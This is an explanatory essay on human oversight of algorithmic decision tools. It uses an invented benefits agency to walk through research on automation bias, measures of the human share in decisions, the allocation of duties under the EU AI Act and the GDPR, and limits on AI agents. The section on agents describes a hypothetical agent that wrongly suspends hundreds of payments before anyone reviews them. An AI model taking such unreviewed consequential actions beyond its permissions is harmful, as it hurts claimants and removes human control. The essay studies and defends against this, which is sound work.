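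In their definition, Sterz and colleagues also deliberately leave open how much power or knowledge is enough, because a factory and an admissions office need different amounts. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) judges oversight more directly by how much it reduces the likelihood or severity of harm, counting risks from human intervention as well as from the AI. An organisation can measure this in a pilot, then use the four conditions to work out what went wrong. If the caseworkers missed most of the bad flags because they did not know the error rate, the agency can tell them, but that will not help much if they were exhausted.

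Some remedies can either improve oversight or weaken it. Sterz and colleagues suggest that a reviewer who expects to explain her decisions may be more attentive. But if she has to file a report only when she overrides the system, she may let a doubtful output stand because she cannot think of a good enough explanation. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adopts the four conditions and adds ideas from research on work design. Designers cannot stop people with bad intentions from overseeing badly, but a satisfying job may make good intentions more likely.

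### Checklists and experiments

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways of checking whether oversight works. The paper is about the EU AI Act, which requires effective oversight of high-risk systems, but the problem is the same where no law requires oversight.

An auditor with a checklist asks, for example, whether there is a stop button and whether the overseers have had adequate training. This kind of audit needs few resources, but an organisation can pass it without its overseers catching any errors. Suppose the invented agency gives its caseworkers an override button, a half-day course and a leaflet about automation bias. It can satisfy all three items on the checklist even if the caseworkers still suspend nearly every flagged claim.

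The alternative is to have overseers work with the system for a set time and see whether they notice bad outputs and override them correctly. Langer and colleagues point out that this takes people who know how to run such studies, and that the results may not carry over to another setting. It is also unclear how often to repeat the test, for instance after a software update or when new staff arrive. Some questions have no agreed right answer to test against. Fairness, for example, has several definitions, and no system can satisfy all of them at once.

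They suggest combining the two approaches, for example by running an experiment when a checklist's result is unclear. This would not help the invented agency, whose checklist gives a clear but misleading result. They also warn, more usefully, that without concrete standards an organisation can defend almost any arrangement in hindsight as the best possible one. So the head of the agency should write down what would count as failure before she sees the results.

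A benefits agency has an easier task than many organisations, because investigators can usually establish whether a claimant declared her income. Even so, old case files are not an entirely reliable source of right answers. If the agency investigated only claims that looked suspicious, some of the claims it recorded as in order are not, and investigators would have to examine a random sample of them. The caseworkers should also work at their normal pace of about 200 files a month. If they have an hour for each file in the pilot and ten minutes afterwards, the pilot will show only what they could do with more time.

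### Putting a number on the human share

*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) proposes a measure meant to capture a person's causal responsibility, meaning her own share in determining what happens. Unlike counting corrected mistakes, using this measure doesn't require knowing the right answers. The paper's example is a weapon that classifies targets, but the measure applies to any tool that advises a person who then decides.

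A colleague who can see the tool's flags could try to guess the caseworker's decision on each claim. If he can guess every decision from the flags, she has added nothing to them. If the flags don't help him at all, the decisions seem to come entirely from her.

Entropy, a quantity from information theory, measures how uncertain such a guess is. For a yes-or-no decision that comes out "yes" with probability p, it is

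H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

This equals 1 bit when both answers are equally likely and 0 when the answer is certain. A 90–10 split gives 0.47 bits.

Let X be the human's action and Y the tool's output. H(X) is the colleague's uncertainty about the action before he looks at the flag. H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty he has left once he has looked. The human share is the fraction that remains:

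human responsibility = H(X|Y) / H(X).

Suppose the invented agency runs a pilot with 100 flagged and 100 unflagged claims, and a caseworker suspends 90 of the flagged claims and 10 of the unflagged ones. She suspends half of the 200 claims, so H(X) is 1 bit. Within each group her decisions split 90 to 10, so H(X|Y) is 0.47 bits, and her score is also 0.47.

A second caseworker suspends 99 of the flagged claims and one of the unflagged. H(X) is still 1 bit, but a 99–1 split leaves only 0.08 bits, so she scores 0.08. The first caseworker departed from the tool in 20 of 200 cases and the second in two, so the first's score of 0.47 does not mean that she decided 47 per cent of the cases herself.

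The same result follows from the joint entropy H(X,Y), which is the uncertainty about the flag and the action taken together. It equals the uncertainty about the flag plus whatever uncertainty about the action remains once the flag is known:

H(X,Y) = H(Y) + H(X|Y).

The numerator is therefore H(X,Y) − H(Y). For the first caseworker this is 1.47 − 1, or 0.47 again. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019), a later paper, misprints the numerator as H(X,Y) − H(X). The misprint makes no difference in this pilot, where H(X) and H(Y) are both 1 bit. But for a caseworker who suspended 60 flagged claims and no unflagged ones, it would change the score from the correct 0.55 to 0.69.

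### What the score leaves out

A caseworker who tosses a coin for every claim gets a perfect score of 1, because the flags don't help predict her decisions. The formula therefore cannot distinguish judgement from random choice.

A higher score also doesn't mean better decisions. If the pilot resembles the agency's monthly caseload, about 47 of the 100 flagged claims are irregular, as is about one of the unflagged claims. Each caseworker suspends 100 claims in total, so if both suspend all 48 irregular ones, which is a generous assumption, each also suspends 52 people who have done nothing wrong. They then make the same number of mistakes, although one scores nearly six times as high as the other.

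The score also can't show whether the tool caused the caseworker's decisions. Suppose the first caseworker had read all 200 files without seeing the flags, and had suspended 90 of the flagged claims and 10 of the others. Her score would still be 0.47, though the tool had no influence on her. People and tools often agree because both are responding to the same facts. To separate agreement from influence, the agency would have to hide the flags in some cases and compare the decisions with those made when the flags were visible. The experiment with pathologists did something similar when it asked them for an estimate before showing them the AI's.

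The score also depends on the procedure the reviewer works under. The agency's caseworkers normally open only flagged files, so the tool in effect decides the other 9,400 claims. Even if the caseworkers judged every flagged file correctly, clearing all 320 wrong flags and suspending all 280 irregular claims, their share in the month's 10,000 decisions would be only 0.32.

Douer and Meyer note that the model assumes stable behaviour, with no learning or fatigue, and leaves out time. Under these assumptions, it makes no difference whether a system waits for the operator's approval or goes ahead unless she objects. In a busy office it probably does, because a caseworker who falls behind would suspend nobody under the first arrangement and everybody under the second. The measure is also an average over many decisions, so it cannot determine how responsible someone was for a particular suspension.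 *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) describes applying the model to real-life responsibility as an initial step.

In a pilot, the score is most useful as a warning. If it is near zero and the tool is often wrong, the reviewers are passing on the tool's errors. A high score means very little until someone has compared the decisions with the right answers.

### When a larger share makes things worse

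Douer and Meyer tested the model with 60 students at Tel Aviv University, who played factory quality inspectors. Each student saw a rectangle representing an item on a screen and decided whether the item was intact or defective. Defective items were longer on average, but the lengths of intact and defective items overlapped. A red or green square showed an automated aid's conclusion. Students gained a point for a correct answer, lost one for rejecting an intact item and two for accepting a defective one.

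In the experiment, half the students had an easy version of the task, with little overlap between the groups of rectangles, and half had a hard version. Every student worked with both an accurate and an inaccurate aid. Douer and Meyer measured accuracy as sensitivity, the distance between the two groups' averages in standard deviations. Sensitivity was 2.3 for students with the easy version and for the accurate aid, and 1.0 for students with the hard version and for the inaccurate aid. The accurate aid caught 87 per cent of the defective items and wrongly rejected 13 per cent of the intact ones. The inaccurate aid caught 69 per cent and wrongly rejected 31 per cent.

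In the table, the ideal share is what the model predicts for a perfectly rational person who knows how accurate the aid is.

| Student | Aid | Ideal share | Measured share | Best possible joint sensitivity | Actual joint sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak | 69% | 77% | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Weak | Strong | 12% | 46% | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| Strong | Weak | 87% | 85% | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| Strong | Strong | 47% | 60% | 3.0 | 2.6 |

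The predictions are fairly good except for weak students with a strong aid, who were predicted to contribute 12 per cent but contributed 46. Their joint sensitivity with the aid was 2.0, below the 2.3 of the aid alone, so they would have done better to ignore the rectangles and follow the coloured square. Douer and Meyer think these students overestimated their ability. In a second experiment with 30 other students, weak students with a strong aid contributed 43 per cent.

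This is a difficulty for anyone who wants human involvement to be "meaningful". The extra involvement made the results worse, but a regulator looking only at the shares would prefer 46 per cent to 12. In the 2018 model, the ideal share drops below 20 per cent once the tool's sensitivity is more than twice the person's. Douer and Meyer conclude that designers and regulators will have to choose, case by case, between using a tool's full capability and keeping people involved while accepting somewhat worse performance. They also worry that organisations will compromise by adding people merely to satisfy the rules.

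But contribution and accuracy conflict only when the tool is much better than the person. The strong students with the strong aid reached 2.6, which neither could have reached alone, with a share of 60 per cent. They had information of their own to combine with the aid's. The invented agency's caseworkers can check payslips and make phone calls, and more than half of the flags they receive are wrong, so they should have plenty to add. A share near zero would therefore be a bad sign. It would be less worrying if the tool had all the information available to the reviewer and assessed it much more accurately, but the organisation should then stop describing the reviewer as a safeguard.

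An aid in the second experiment, which resembles the agency's tool more closely, caught 99.6 per cent of the defective items but also rejected 65 per cent of the intact ones, so its red signals were right only about half the time. The students relied on it too little, contributing 85 per cent when the ideal was 73 per cent. With the aid, they reached a sensitivity of 1.0, which they should have managed without it. Ideal use would have raised this to 1.4. They made too little use of the green signals, which were right 99 per cent of the time. Frequent false alarms may therefore lead people to neglect a tool even when it is reliable.

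These findings don't transfer directly to a benefits office, because the students judged rectangles and learned after each one whether they were right, whereas caseworkers may never find out. The students rated their own contributions fairly accurately, but their ratings depended more on how good they thought the aid was than on how much they had contributed. An agency could reasonably ask its reviewers how much they think they contribute, as long as it also measures their contribution.

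### Feeling responsible without a real choice

*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) studied how responsible people feel, which is a separate question from how much they contribute. Its 274 participants oversaw a simulated delivery drone. They watched ten short videos of the drone in difficulty, for example because of bad weather, and had up to seven seconds each time to pick one of six actions or reject them all. Depending on the group, an AI system left six, four, two or one of the actions available and greyed out the others as unsafe. The available actions included a correct one in each of the first nine videos, but in the tenth every action led to a crash. Participants then rated how morally responsible they, the AI and its developer were.

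People with only one available action felt less responsible than those in any other group. They also felt that they knew less and had less to do with the crash. Ratings of the developer did not differ significantly between the groups, so participants who felt less responsible did not shift that responsibility to the developer. This looks rather like a small-scale responsibility gap, although it is a gap in how people feel, and they may be mistaken about who is responsible.

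It is less clear what participants thought of the AI. According to the abstract, their ratings of it did not differ between conditions, but the results section gives a significant difference between the groups with one and six actions. There is a smaller discrepancy in how often participants rejected every action. The discussion gives 44 of 2,800 decisions, but the counts for the four groups add up to 50. Both are under 2 per cent. Faas and colleagues suggest that people seldom did this because it was a pseudo-choice that could not have saved the drone.

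They infer that designers can safely remove bad options as long as a meaningful choice remains. But the experiment gives designers little reason to do so, because cutting six actions to four or two had no detectable benefit, and decisions were more accurate only in the group with a single action.

A further doubt is that no action could have prevented the crash in the last video, so even the participants with six actions had only pseudo-choices there. If they had that crash in mind when they answered, they felt responsible because they had several buttons to press, whether or not the buttons could help. Faas and colleagues warn that designers may add pseudo-choices to make people feel responsible, and they agree with Sterz and colleagues that such oversight is neither effective nor a basis for holding anyone morally responsible.

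The participants were online volunteers with no real drone at stake, and professional overseers may feel differently. Still, an organisation should not treat a reviewer's sense of responsibility as evidence that she has a real choice. In its pilot, the invented agency should check this more directly by following up every claim a caseworker clears to see whether the money would have arrived. If the "continue payment" button sends the claim to a queue that nobody reads until after the rent is due, the caseworker has a pseudo-choice, even if she feels responsible.

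### Green's objection

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) doubts that human oversight deserves the central place governments give it. Of the 41 laws, proposals, guidelines and other documents he examined, 20 restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasised human discretion and 7 asked for "meaningful" human input. He finds two flaws in these policies.

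Most of the evidence suggests that people cannot do what policies requiring human oversight of algorithms ask of them. People are bad at judging when to override an algorithm, and training reduces automation bias without eliminating it. Explanations can even increase people's trust in wrong advice. Police in London believed that a facial recognition system's matches were correct about three times as often as they actually were. American judges regularly depart from risk scores, but often to detain people the tool recommended releasing, and they tend to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

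Green also objects that a rule requiring human oversight makes a bad tool look acceptable. An agency can praise its algorithm for being more accurate than people, then answer critics by saying that a person makes the final decision. He gives the example of the Austrian employment service, which called its algorithm objective and precise but also described it as merely a "second opinion". After police in Detroit arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief and the companies behind the system blamed the investigators. The chief had said that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green thinks the chief and the companies were more responsible than the officers, because they had chosen to introduce the system.

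Green also thinks that the case for overrides is contradictory. If officials trust a tool so little that they expect people to override it constantly, they should improve it or stop using it. He finds a similar contradiction in *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score but not to let it determine the sentence. The court upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score has no purpose if it may never change a sentence. His objection seems right about the court's reasoning in *Loomis*, but a tool could change some decisions without determining all of them.

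Sterz and colleagues answer the first objection by pointing out that the evidence is mixed. In some studies, operators did catch the errors of automated systems. Some designs are also promising. In one, the software offers a short list that very probably contains the right answer and a person chooses from it, which improved accuracy on some tasks. Green himself mentions child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who overrode many of an algorithm's errors, and he says that how much oversight could improve is an open empirical question.

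How much a reviewer contributes depends largely on whether she has information the tool lacks. Green argues that checking a prediction is harder than making one, and that agencies adopt algorithms because the algorithms predict better than staff do. But a caseworker who reads a claimant's payslip can notice that the tool has got that claimant wrong, even if it predicts better than she does overall. Green would reply that people give too much weight to whatever a tool emphasises, and that the caseworker may never get as far as the payslip. That is what happened in the invented case. Both arguments rest on predictions about what reviewers will do, which a particular office can test with a pilot.

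The second objection is harder to answer with a pilot. Green holds that even reliable oversight would let leaders and suppliers avoid answering for their decision to use the tool. His opponents can reply that this depends on what else an organisation does, because managers can still answer for the purchase when there is a reviewer. That is true, but the examples from Austria and Detroit show how convenient it is for organisations to overlook managers' responsibility.

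Green would keep human oversight, but he proposes that an agency first justify in writing why it should use an algorithm, with evidence that the planned oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. The public would review the justification, and the agency could not use the tool until it had approval. On this view, a successful pilot is necessary but not enough, because some tools are unacceptable whatever the human reviewer does. The obvious weakness is that the agency would be testing its own plan and could choose easy cases. Requiring the agency to publish its method and its standard for success in advance would make this harder to hide.

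The invented agency might require caseworkers to clear at least 40 of the roughly 53 wrong flags in the pilot and release no more than five of the 47 irregular claims. If they clear only ten wrong flags, the head could tell them the error rate, give them more time and repeat the test with new claims. If they fail again, she should have the tool repaired or do without it. Requiring a caseworker's signature on each suspension would not make up for a failed test.

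## Dividing duties among designers, deployers and users

If the pilot succeeds and the head of the invented benefits agency decides to use the tool, she still has to settle who does what. She should do this before launch, when nobody yet knows which task will be neglected. In the workplaces Lee and colleagues studied, organisations had often introduced AI systems to improve productivity or coordination, and the workers' role had emerged only afterwards. The researchers recommend asking beforehand where in the chain of decisions the AI will be used, who will be accountable for its outputs, and what the workers will need as a result.

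These questions treat the AI system as one thing in one place. The agency's tool affects a claimant through several choices, which different people make, so it helps to divide the duties choice by choice:

1. List every choice that shapes the outcome.
2. For each choice, find out who controls it and who knows its risks.
3. Give the duty to that party.
4. Check that the party has the time, information and authority to carry it out.

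To make the list, the head can trace one bad outcome back to its causes. In the seasonal worker's case, that means working back from the suspended payment to the caseworker's workload, the threshold that triggered the flag and the old cases the designer used to train the tool. The head should then identify who can restore the money.

Nobody will remember making some of the choices. Suppose whoever installed the software accepted a setting that holds every flagged payment until a caseworker clears it. If one of the three caseworkers is off sick for a week, about 50 people will go unpaid, though nobody decided to suspend their payments.

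A party controls a choice if it could change that choice next month without anyone else's permission. It counts as knowing the risks if it is aware of them or could learn of them with reasonable effort.

The party that controls how a tool is built often lacks knowledge that its users have. The designer decides what data to train the model on, but the agency knows how many of its claimants do seasonal work. Custers, Lahmann and Scott (2025), in *From liability gaps to liability overlaps*, distinguish diagnosing a risk from responding to it, and point out that someone who cannot solve a problem may still be responsible for telling those who can. So the agency should have a duty to tell the designer about its seasonal workers, and the designer should have a duty to test the tool on them.

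For the invented agency, the result might look like this:

| Choice | Who controls it | Who knows the risks | Duty | What they need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Designer | Designer (the data) and agency (its claimants) | Designer tests the tool on groups the agency names and reports the error rates | Old claims with known results |
| Flagging threshold | Operations manager | Operations manager, from closed cases | Set the threshold, write down how many wrong flags to expect, review it monthly | Monthly results and permission to change the setting |
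| Caseload | Operations manager | Caseworkers | Manager keeps flags within the hours available; caseworkers say when files take longer | A staffing budget or freedom to raise the threshold |
| Suspension | Caseworker | Caseworker, once she has spoken to the claimant | Read the file and ring the claimant before suspending | Enough time, the tool's error rate and the power to release a payment |
| Correction | Appeals officer (the money) and designer (the model) | Claimant and appeals officer | Officer repays the money and reports the cause; designer repairs the model | Power to order a payment and a contact at the designer who has to reply |

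The head can check part of the last column with simple arithmetic. Suppose it takes 45 minutes to read a file and ring the claimant, and each caseworker has 100 hours a month for flagged claims. Six hundred flags need 450 hours, but the three caseworkers have only 300, so they cannot carry out their duty however conscientious they are.

The operations manager could hire two more people or raise the threshold. Suppose a higher threshold produces 400 flags a month, of which 220 are irregular claims. Caseworkers could review these within the 300 hours. Wrong flags would fall from 320 to 180, but missed irregular claims would rise from 120 to 180. Reasonable people could disagree about whether this is a good trade, but the manager should decide. If she doesn't, the caseworkers will skim the flagged claims, which is a worse way to settle it.

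### A duty without power

The bank staff who had to justify a loan system's refusals had little authority over them, a problem Lee and colleagues call *accountability-authority asymmetry*. A loan officer recalled that the system had approved one of two friends in very similar situations and refused the other, and he could only say sorry. Two branch managers described bankruptcies connected with medical insurance or natural disasters, where their experience suggested that the system had missed something important about the customer. They had few ways to record such an exception or change the result.

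The formal power to disagree may not be enough. A recruiting director told Lee and colleagues that his team usually went along with the AI's recommendation unless someone had a very strong reason to object, because "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending". So the head of an organisation should also find out what happens to people who do disagree.

At the invented agency, this failure might begin with a sensible-sounding memo, sent after the seasonal worker complains, that makes caseworkers responsible for ensuring the tool treats seasonal workers fairly. A caseworker can clear one claim at a time, but she cannot change the training data or the threshold, and she has no figures on how often the tool flags seasonal workers compared with other people. The agency has given her the designer's and the manager's duties without the means to carry them out. It should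 return those duties to the designer and the manager and leave her with one she can perform, such as reporting when she has cleared several similar claims in a row.

### A power without a duty

Now suppose the tool arrived with a threshold the designer had set for its average customer. The operations manager could change it in a settings menu, but nobody has told her that this is her job. An engineer who has never seen the agency's claims has therefore chosen the number that produces 600 flags a month, 320 of them wrong. When the claimant complains, nobody has neglected a duty, because nobody was given the job of adjusting the threshold for the agency.

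A power that nobody has a duty to use is harder to notice than a duty that someone lacks the power to carry out. An overloaded caseworker will probably complain, whereas a manager who never uses one of her powers has no reason to. The best way to find such powers is to start from the list of choices rather than from existing job descriptions, which contain only the duties somebody has already thought of.

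Legislators can create the same problem. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, allows deployers of high-risk AI systems to process sensitive personal data, such as data about ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct certain serious biases. Its preamble mentions risk-scoring tools that may unfairly keep some groups from public services. But the provision explicitly creates no obligation to look for such biases. Under this rule, the invented agency could choose whether to check if its tool wrongly flags members of an ethnic minority more often than other people. Other laws on discrimination may require more, but even if they don't, the agency can add a duty to check to its own table.

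### Instructions and oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act divides duties mainly between the provider, who is usually the designer, and the deployer. Its strictest rules apply to high-risk systems, which include tools that public authorities use to decide whether to grant, reduce or withdraw benefits. So the invented agency's tool would very probably count as high-risk if the agency were in the EU.

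According to the European Commission's text of *Article 13*, providers must give deployers instructions for use that cover the system's purpose, its level of accuracy, foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy or put people's rights at risk, and the measures for human oversight. The instructions must also describe, "when appropriate", how well the system performs on particular groups. This is close to the table's duty about training data, but the qualification might let the designer of the agency's tool argue that it had no reason to report results for seasonal workers separately.

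An accuracy figure can also be correct but of little use. The agency's tool is right about 9,560 of 10,000 claims, so its designer could truthfully advertise 95.6 per cent accuracy. A tool that never flagged anything would be 96 per cent accurate. The head could not learn from either figure that 53 per cent of the flags are wrong, which is what her caseworkers most need to know.

The designer could not work out that percentage without the agency's help. The tool flags 70 per cent of irregular claims and one in thirty valid ones. If 20 per cent of an agency's claims were irregular, rather than 4 per cent, the tool would flag 1,400 irregular claims and about 267 valid ones, so 84 per cent of its flags would be right. The designer therefore has to supply the two error rates, and the agency has to apply them to its own claims. A duty to provide instructions does little good unless the deployer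 also has a duty to do this calculation.

*Article 14* divides oversight duties too. It requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Providers can build the necessary measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias.

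That last requirement has drawn criticism. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a journal article on the law, argues that the Act divides responsibility for automation bias unevenly between providers and deployers, and that its focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. The invented agency illustrates the problem with context. A designer could put a notice about automation bias on every screen, but the caseworker would still have 200 files to get through, a caseload that the agency can reduce and the designer cannot.

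Article 26, which covers deployers, partly fills this gap. A deployer must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the system and make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative. If it has reason to think using the system as instructed may create certain serious risks, it must inform the provider and the authorities and stop using the system. It must also tell people when it uses a high-risk system in decisions about them.

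The article does not mention time. "Support" could be read to include it, since a reviewer needs time to read a file. But the article also preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources, so an agency could argue that staffing is its own decision. The Act is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, where at least two competent people must usually confirm a match before the deployer acts on it.

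None of these articles gives the caseworker a duty under the Act. Her duties come from her employer, so the employer can comply on paper by naming her as responsible for oversight. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that many teams assume an organisational chart proves they have assigned oversight properly. But a chart cannot show whether the caseworker knows the error rate or has enough time for each file.

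### How a deployer becomes a provider

An organisation can acquire the provider's duties without building a model. Under *Article 25*, this happens if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, modifies one substantially, or changes the purpose of another AI system so that it becomes high-risk. If the invented agency replaced its specialised tool with a general-purpose chatbot and used it to score claims for fraud, the agency would probably become the provider of a high-risk system, with duties to test and document it.

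This follows the principle that duties should go to whoever controls the choice, since the agency decided to use a chatbot on benefit claims. But the agency might know little about how the chatbot works, so Article 25, as the Omnibus amended it, requires the original provider to cooperate, including by handing over documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for tests. The Omnibus also made breaches of this duty punishable by a fine.

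However, the original provider owes none of this help if it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. This is fair to a company that never wanted its chatbot used for benefit decisions. But an agency that ignores such a clause takes on all the provider's duties, with no right under this article to the information it needs to perform them. Agencies should therefore read the licence before they start writing prompts.

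### A delayed start

The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include benefits and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The EU said it postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready, which would have made compliance much more expensive.

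A high-risk system already on the market by the relevant date is generally exempt until its design changes significantly, as are later copies of the same model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. So if the invented agency's tool went on sale in 2027 and never changed much, the seasonal workers could go through the summers of 2028 and 2029 before the rules applied to it.

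The Omnibus also weakened a duty that already applies to all providers and deployers, whether or not their systems are high-risk. They previously had to ensure a sufficient level of "AI literacy" among their staff. Now they must take measures to support its development, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The change matters less for high-risk systems, because Article 26 requires the people assigned to oversee them to be competent and trained. Until the delayed duties apply, a deployer can include them in its purchase contract, and the agency can refuse to buy a tool whose designer will not disclose its error rates.

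### When a score counts as the decision

The first question in data protection law is whether a person made the decision. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law with suitable safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

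In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union made it harder for an organisation to escape Article 22 by having somebody sign each decision. The case, *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), involved a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and supplies the scores to lenders. An applicant who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. The company gave only general information, saying its method was a trade secret, and argued that the lender had made the decision.

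The court held that SCHUFA itself makes an automated decision when it produces the score, if the lender "draws strongly" on that score in deciding whether to offer a contract. Otherwise people would lose the protection of Article 22, because SCHUFA could say it had not decided anything and the lender could not explain a calculation it had never seen.

The judgment moves duties towards whoever produces the score, who may not be whoever wrote the software. SCHUFA ran the calculations itself and sold the results. If the designer in the invented case did the same, it might be in SCHUFA's position. If the agency runs the tool on its own claims, the agency produces the scores and keeps the duties, but a caseworker's signature becomes a weaker defence. The court did not say how strongly a decision-maker has to draw on a score for the ruling to apply, but the agency would have difficulty relying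 on that signature if a caseworker in its own pilot had suspended 99 of 100 flagged claims.

The United Kingdom has rewritten its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. The Act does not fully define meaningful involvement, but an organisation must consider, among other things, how far it reached the decision by profiling, and ministers can specify in regulations what counts. The Act also permits automated decisions more widely than EU law does, provided that people can make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Limits are tighter for decisions that rely on sensitive data. For a British agency, then, whether its caseworkers are meaningfully involved affects what it owes the claimant more than whether it may use the tool.

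### Should duties follow control?

The table assigns each duty to whoever controls the choice. Custers and colleagues describe several bases for responsibility, including fault, the ability to prevent harm and benefit from the activity, and argue that all of them assume some control. But they also point out that nobody has complete control over complex technology, and each party can use this as an excuse. A company could even give up control on purpose to avoid the duty, for instance by selling its tool with no means of monitoring errors. It is therefore better to assign duties by what a party could reasonably have arranged to control than by what it controls now.

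On the rival view that duty follows benefit, whoever gains from an activity should bear some of the responsibility for it. Custers and colleagues think this could become more important for highly autonomous systems, whose harms the people involved may be unable to foresee or prevent. It seems unfair for the invented agency to save money by suspending payments while the seasonal worker bears the losses from its mistakes. But benefit is more useful for deciding who should pay for the testing, extra caseworkers and repayments, and is a poor guide to who should do what. The finance ministry, for example, may gain more than anyone from lower welfare spending, but it cannot test a model or check a payslip.

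Many organisations prefer to name one owner, and aviation offers a good model for this. If an engine fails, Custers and colleagues explain, the airline can turn to the aircraft's manufacturer without finding out which subcontractor supplied the engine, and the manufacturer can pursue the supplier. Similarly, a claimant should be able to ring one office at the agency without knowing who set the threshold. But an owner may end up paying for other people's mistakes. Passengers can claim against an airline, which can then sue whoever caused the harm, but airlines seldom do because suing is expensive and can disrupt important contracts. If the agency always repaid claimants and never pursued the designer, the designer would have little reason to improve the model.

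Custers and colleagues favour shared responsibility. They argue that designing, deploying and using AI overlap, because designers keep updating systems and often train them on data from the people who use them. Each party should therefore share responsibility in proportion to its role. One way to put this into law would be to presume that everyone involved is liable unless they can show they owed no duty of care. Custers and colleagues accept that their approach might discourage innovation and would not close every gap.

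They are right that the stages overlap. The agency's closed cases, for example, may become the designer's next training data. But if everyone is responsible for seasonal workers, each may wait for the others to act. Custers and colleagues recognise this danger in one of their types of liability gap, where several parties are liable and all escape by blaming each other. Sharing works better for warnings than for actions, so anyone who notices a problem with seasonal workers should have to report it, but one named person should have to change the threshold.

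The invented agency would do best to assign most tasks according to who has control. It should also appoint a single owner whom claimants can contact and who is senior enough to make the operations manager and the designer act.

### When an AI agent acts without asking

In the example so far, the tool flags a claim and a person decides what to do about it. An AI agent can take a series of actions towards a goal without a person approving each one. Suppose the agency replaces its tool with an agent that reads the claim, writes to the employer for payslips, suspends the payment and sends the claimant a letter. The caseworker would then be monitoring a list of actions the agent had already taken.

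The "suspension" row of the table has to change, because the caseworker no longer makes that choice. The important choice is now what the agent may do without asking, and it belongs to whoever sets the agent's permissions, perhaps the operations manager. If she allows it to suspend payments, she must ensure that someone reads the file and hears the claimant before a suspension. She cannot pass these duties to the caseworker by calling the caseworker the "human in the loop". Lee and colleagues review research that includes a proposal for people to grant agents limited permissions while remaining accountable for what the agents do. For the agency, the simplest limit would be to let the agent collect payslips and draft letters but not change any payments.

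If the manager lets the agent suspend payments, she has to consider its speed. Three caseworkers need a month to get through 600 flags, which gives claimants time to complain before the same mistake has been repeated many times. An agent might finish in an afternoon. If it suspended every flagged claim, 320 people would wrongly lose their money before anyone had read a complaint. Limiting it to 20 suspensions a day, with no more until someone had checked them, would reduce this to about 11 people at a time. The table needs a new row for this limit, and whoever owns the limit should not have targets that depend on raising it.

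Stopping the agent also becomes a separate duty. Article 14 requires oversight measures to suit a system's level of autonomy and mentions a stop button or similar procedure that halts the system "in a safe state". For a factory robot, a safe state may mean that the arm stops moving. But if the benefits agent stops after suspending a payment and before sending the letter, the claimant has lost her money and does not know it. A safe stop would have to restore payments suspended without review, so the designer must make the agent's actions reversible, and someone at the agency must have the authority to reverse them.

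The Omnibus includes "Agentic AI" in a list of technology codes for the bodies that assess AI systems before they go on sale, but Articles 13, 14, 25 and 26 contain no separate rules for agents. Under the general rules, an agency that instructs a general-purpose agent to decide benefit claims is changing the system's purpose, which may make the agency its provider. The manager who writes those instructions is then doing part of the designer's work, and somebody has to test them as carefully as they would test a model. If the agent suspends a payment with no person involved, the decision is almost certainly solely automated under the GDPR, so the agency would need a law that authorises such suspensions before it switched the agent on.

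## Designing the tool so that people think before they accept

A caseworker who has a clear duty and enough time, and who knows the tool's error rate, may still accept a wrong flag without much thought. What her screen shows, and in what order, partly determines how likely this is. The designer controls most of that, so before signing the contract, the head of the invented benefits agency should find out what the designer is willing to change.

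### Why explanations often fail

Displaying a reason under each flag, such as "Income in July was four times the monthly average", may not help the caseworker notice poor reasons and reject those flags, because explanations have mostly failed to help people in this way in experiments. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reviews studies in which people who received wrong advice with an explanation decided worse than they would have with no advice. *Accepting AI’s Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, describes another experiment, in which explanations made people more likely to accept an answer whether or not it was correct.

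Buçinca and colleagues explain this with dual-process theory, which distinguishes fast, automatic thinking from slow, effortful thinking. Judging every explanation on its merits takes effort, which people avoid when they can, so they form a general impression of how good the AI is instead. The mere presence of an explanation can improve that impression.

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) suggest that people decide strategically whether to rely on advice. Someone who receives advice can accept it, check it or do the task alone. She weighs, perhaps unconsciously, the effort of each option against the benefit of a right answer. An explanation changes her choice only if it makes checking easier. Explanations in many earlier experiments didn't. For example, if an AI answers a question about a passage and explains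 its answer, checking the explanation takes about as much work as reading the passage.

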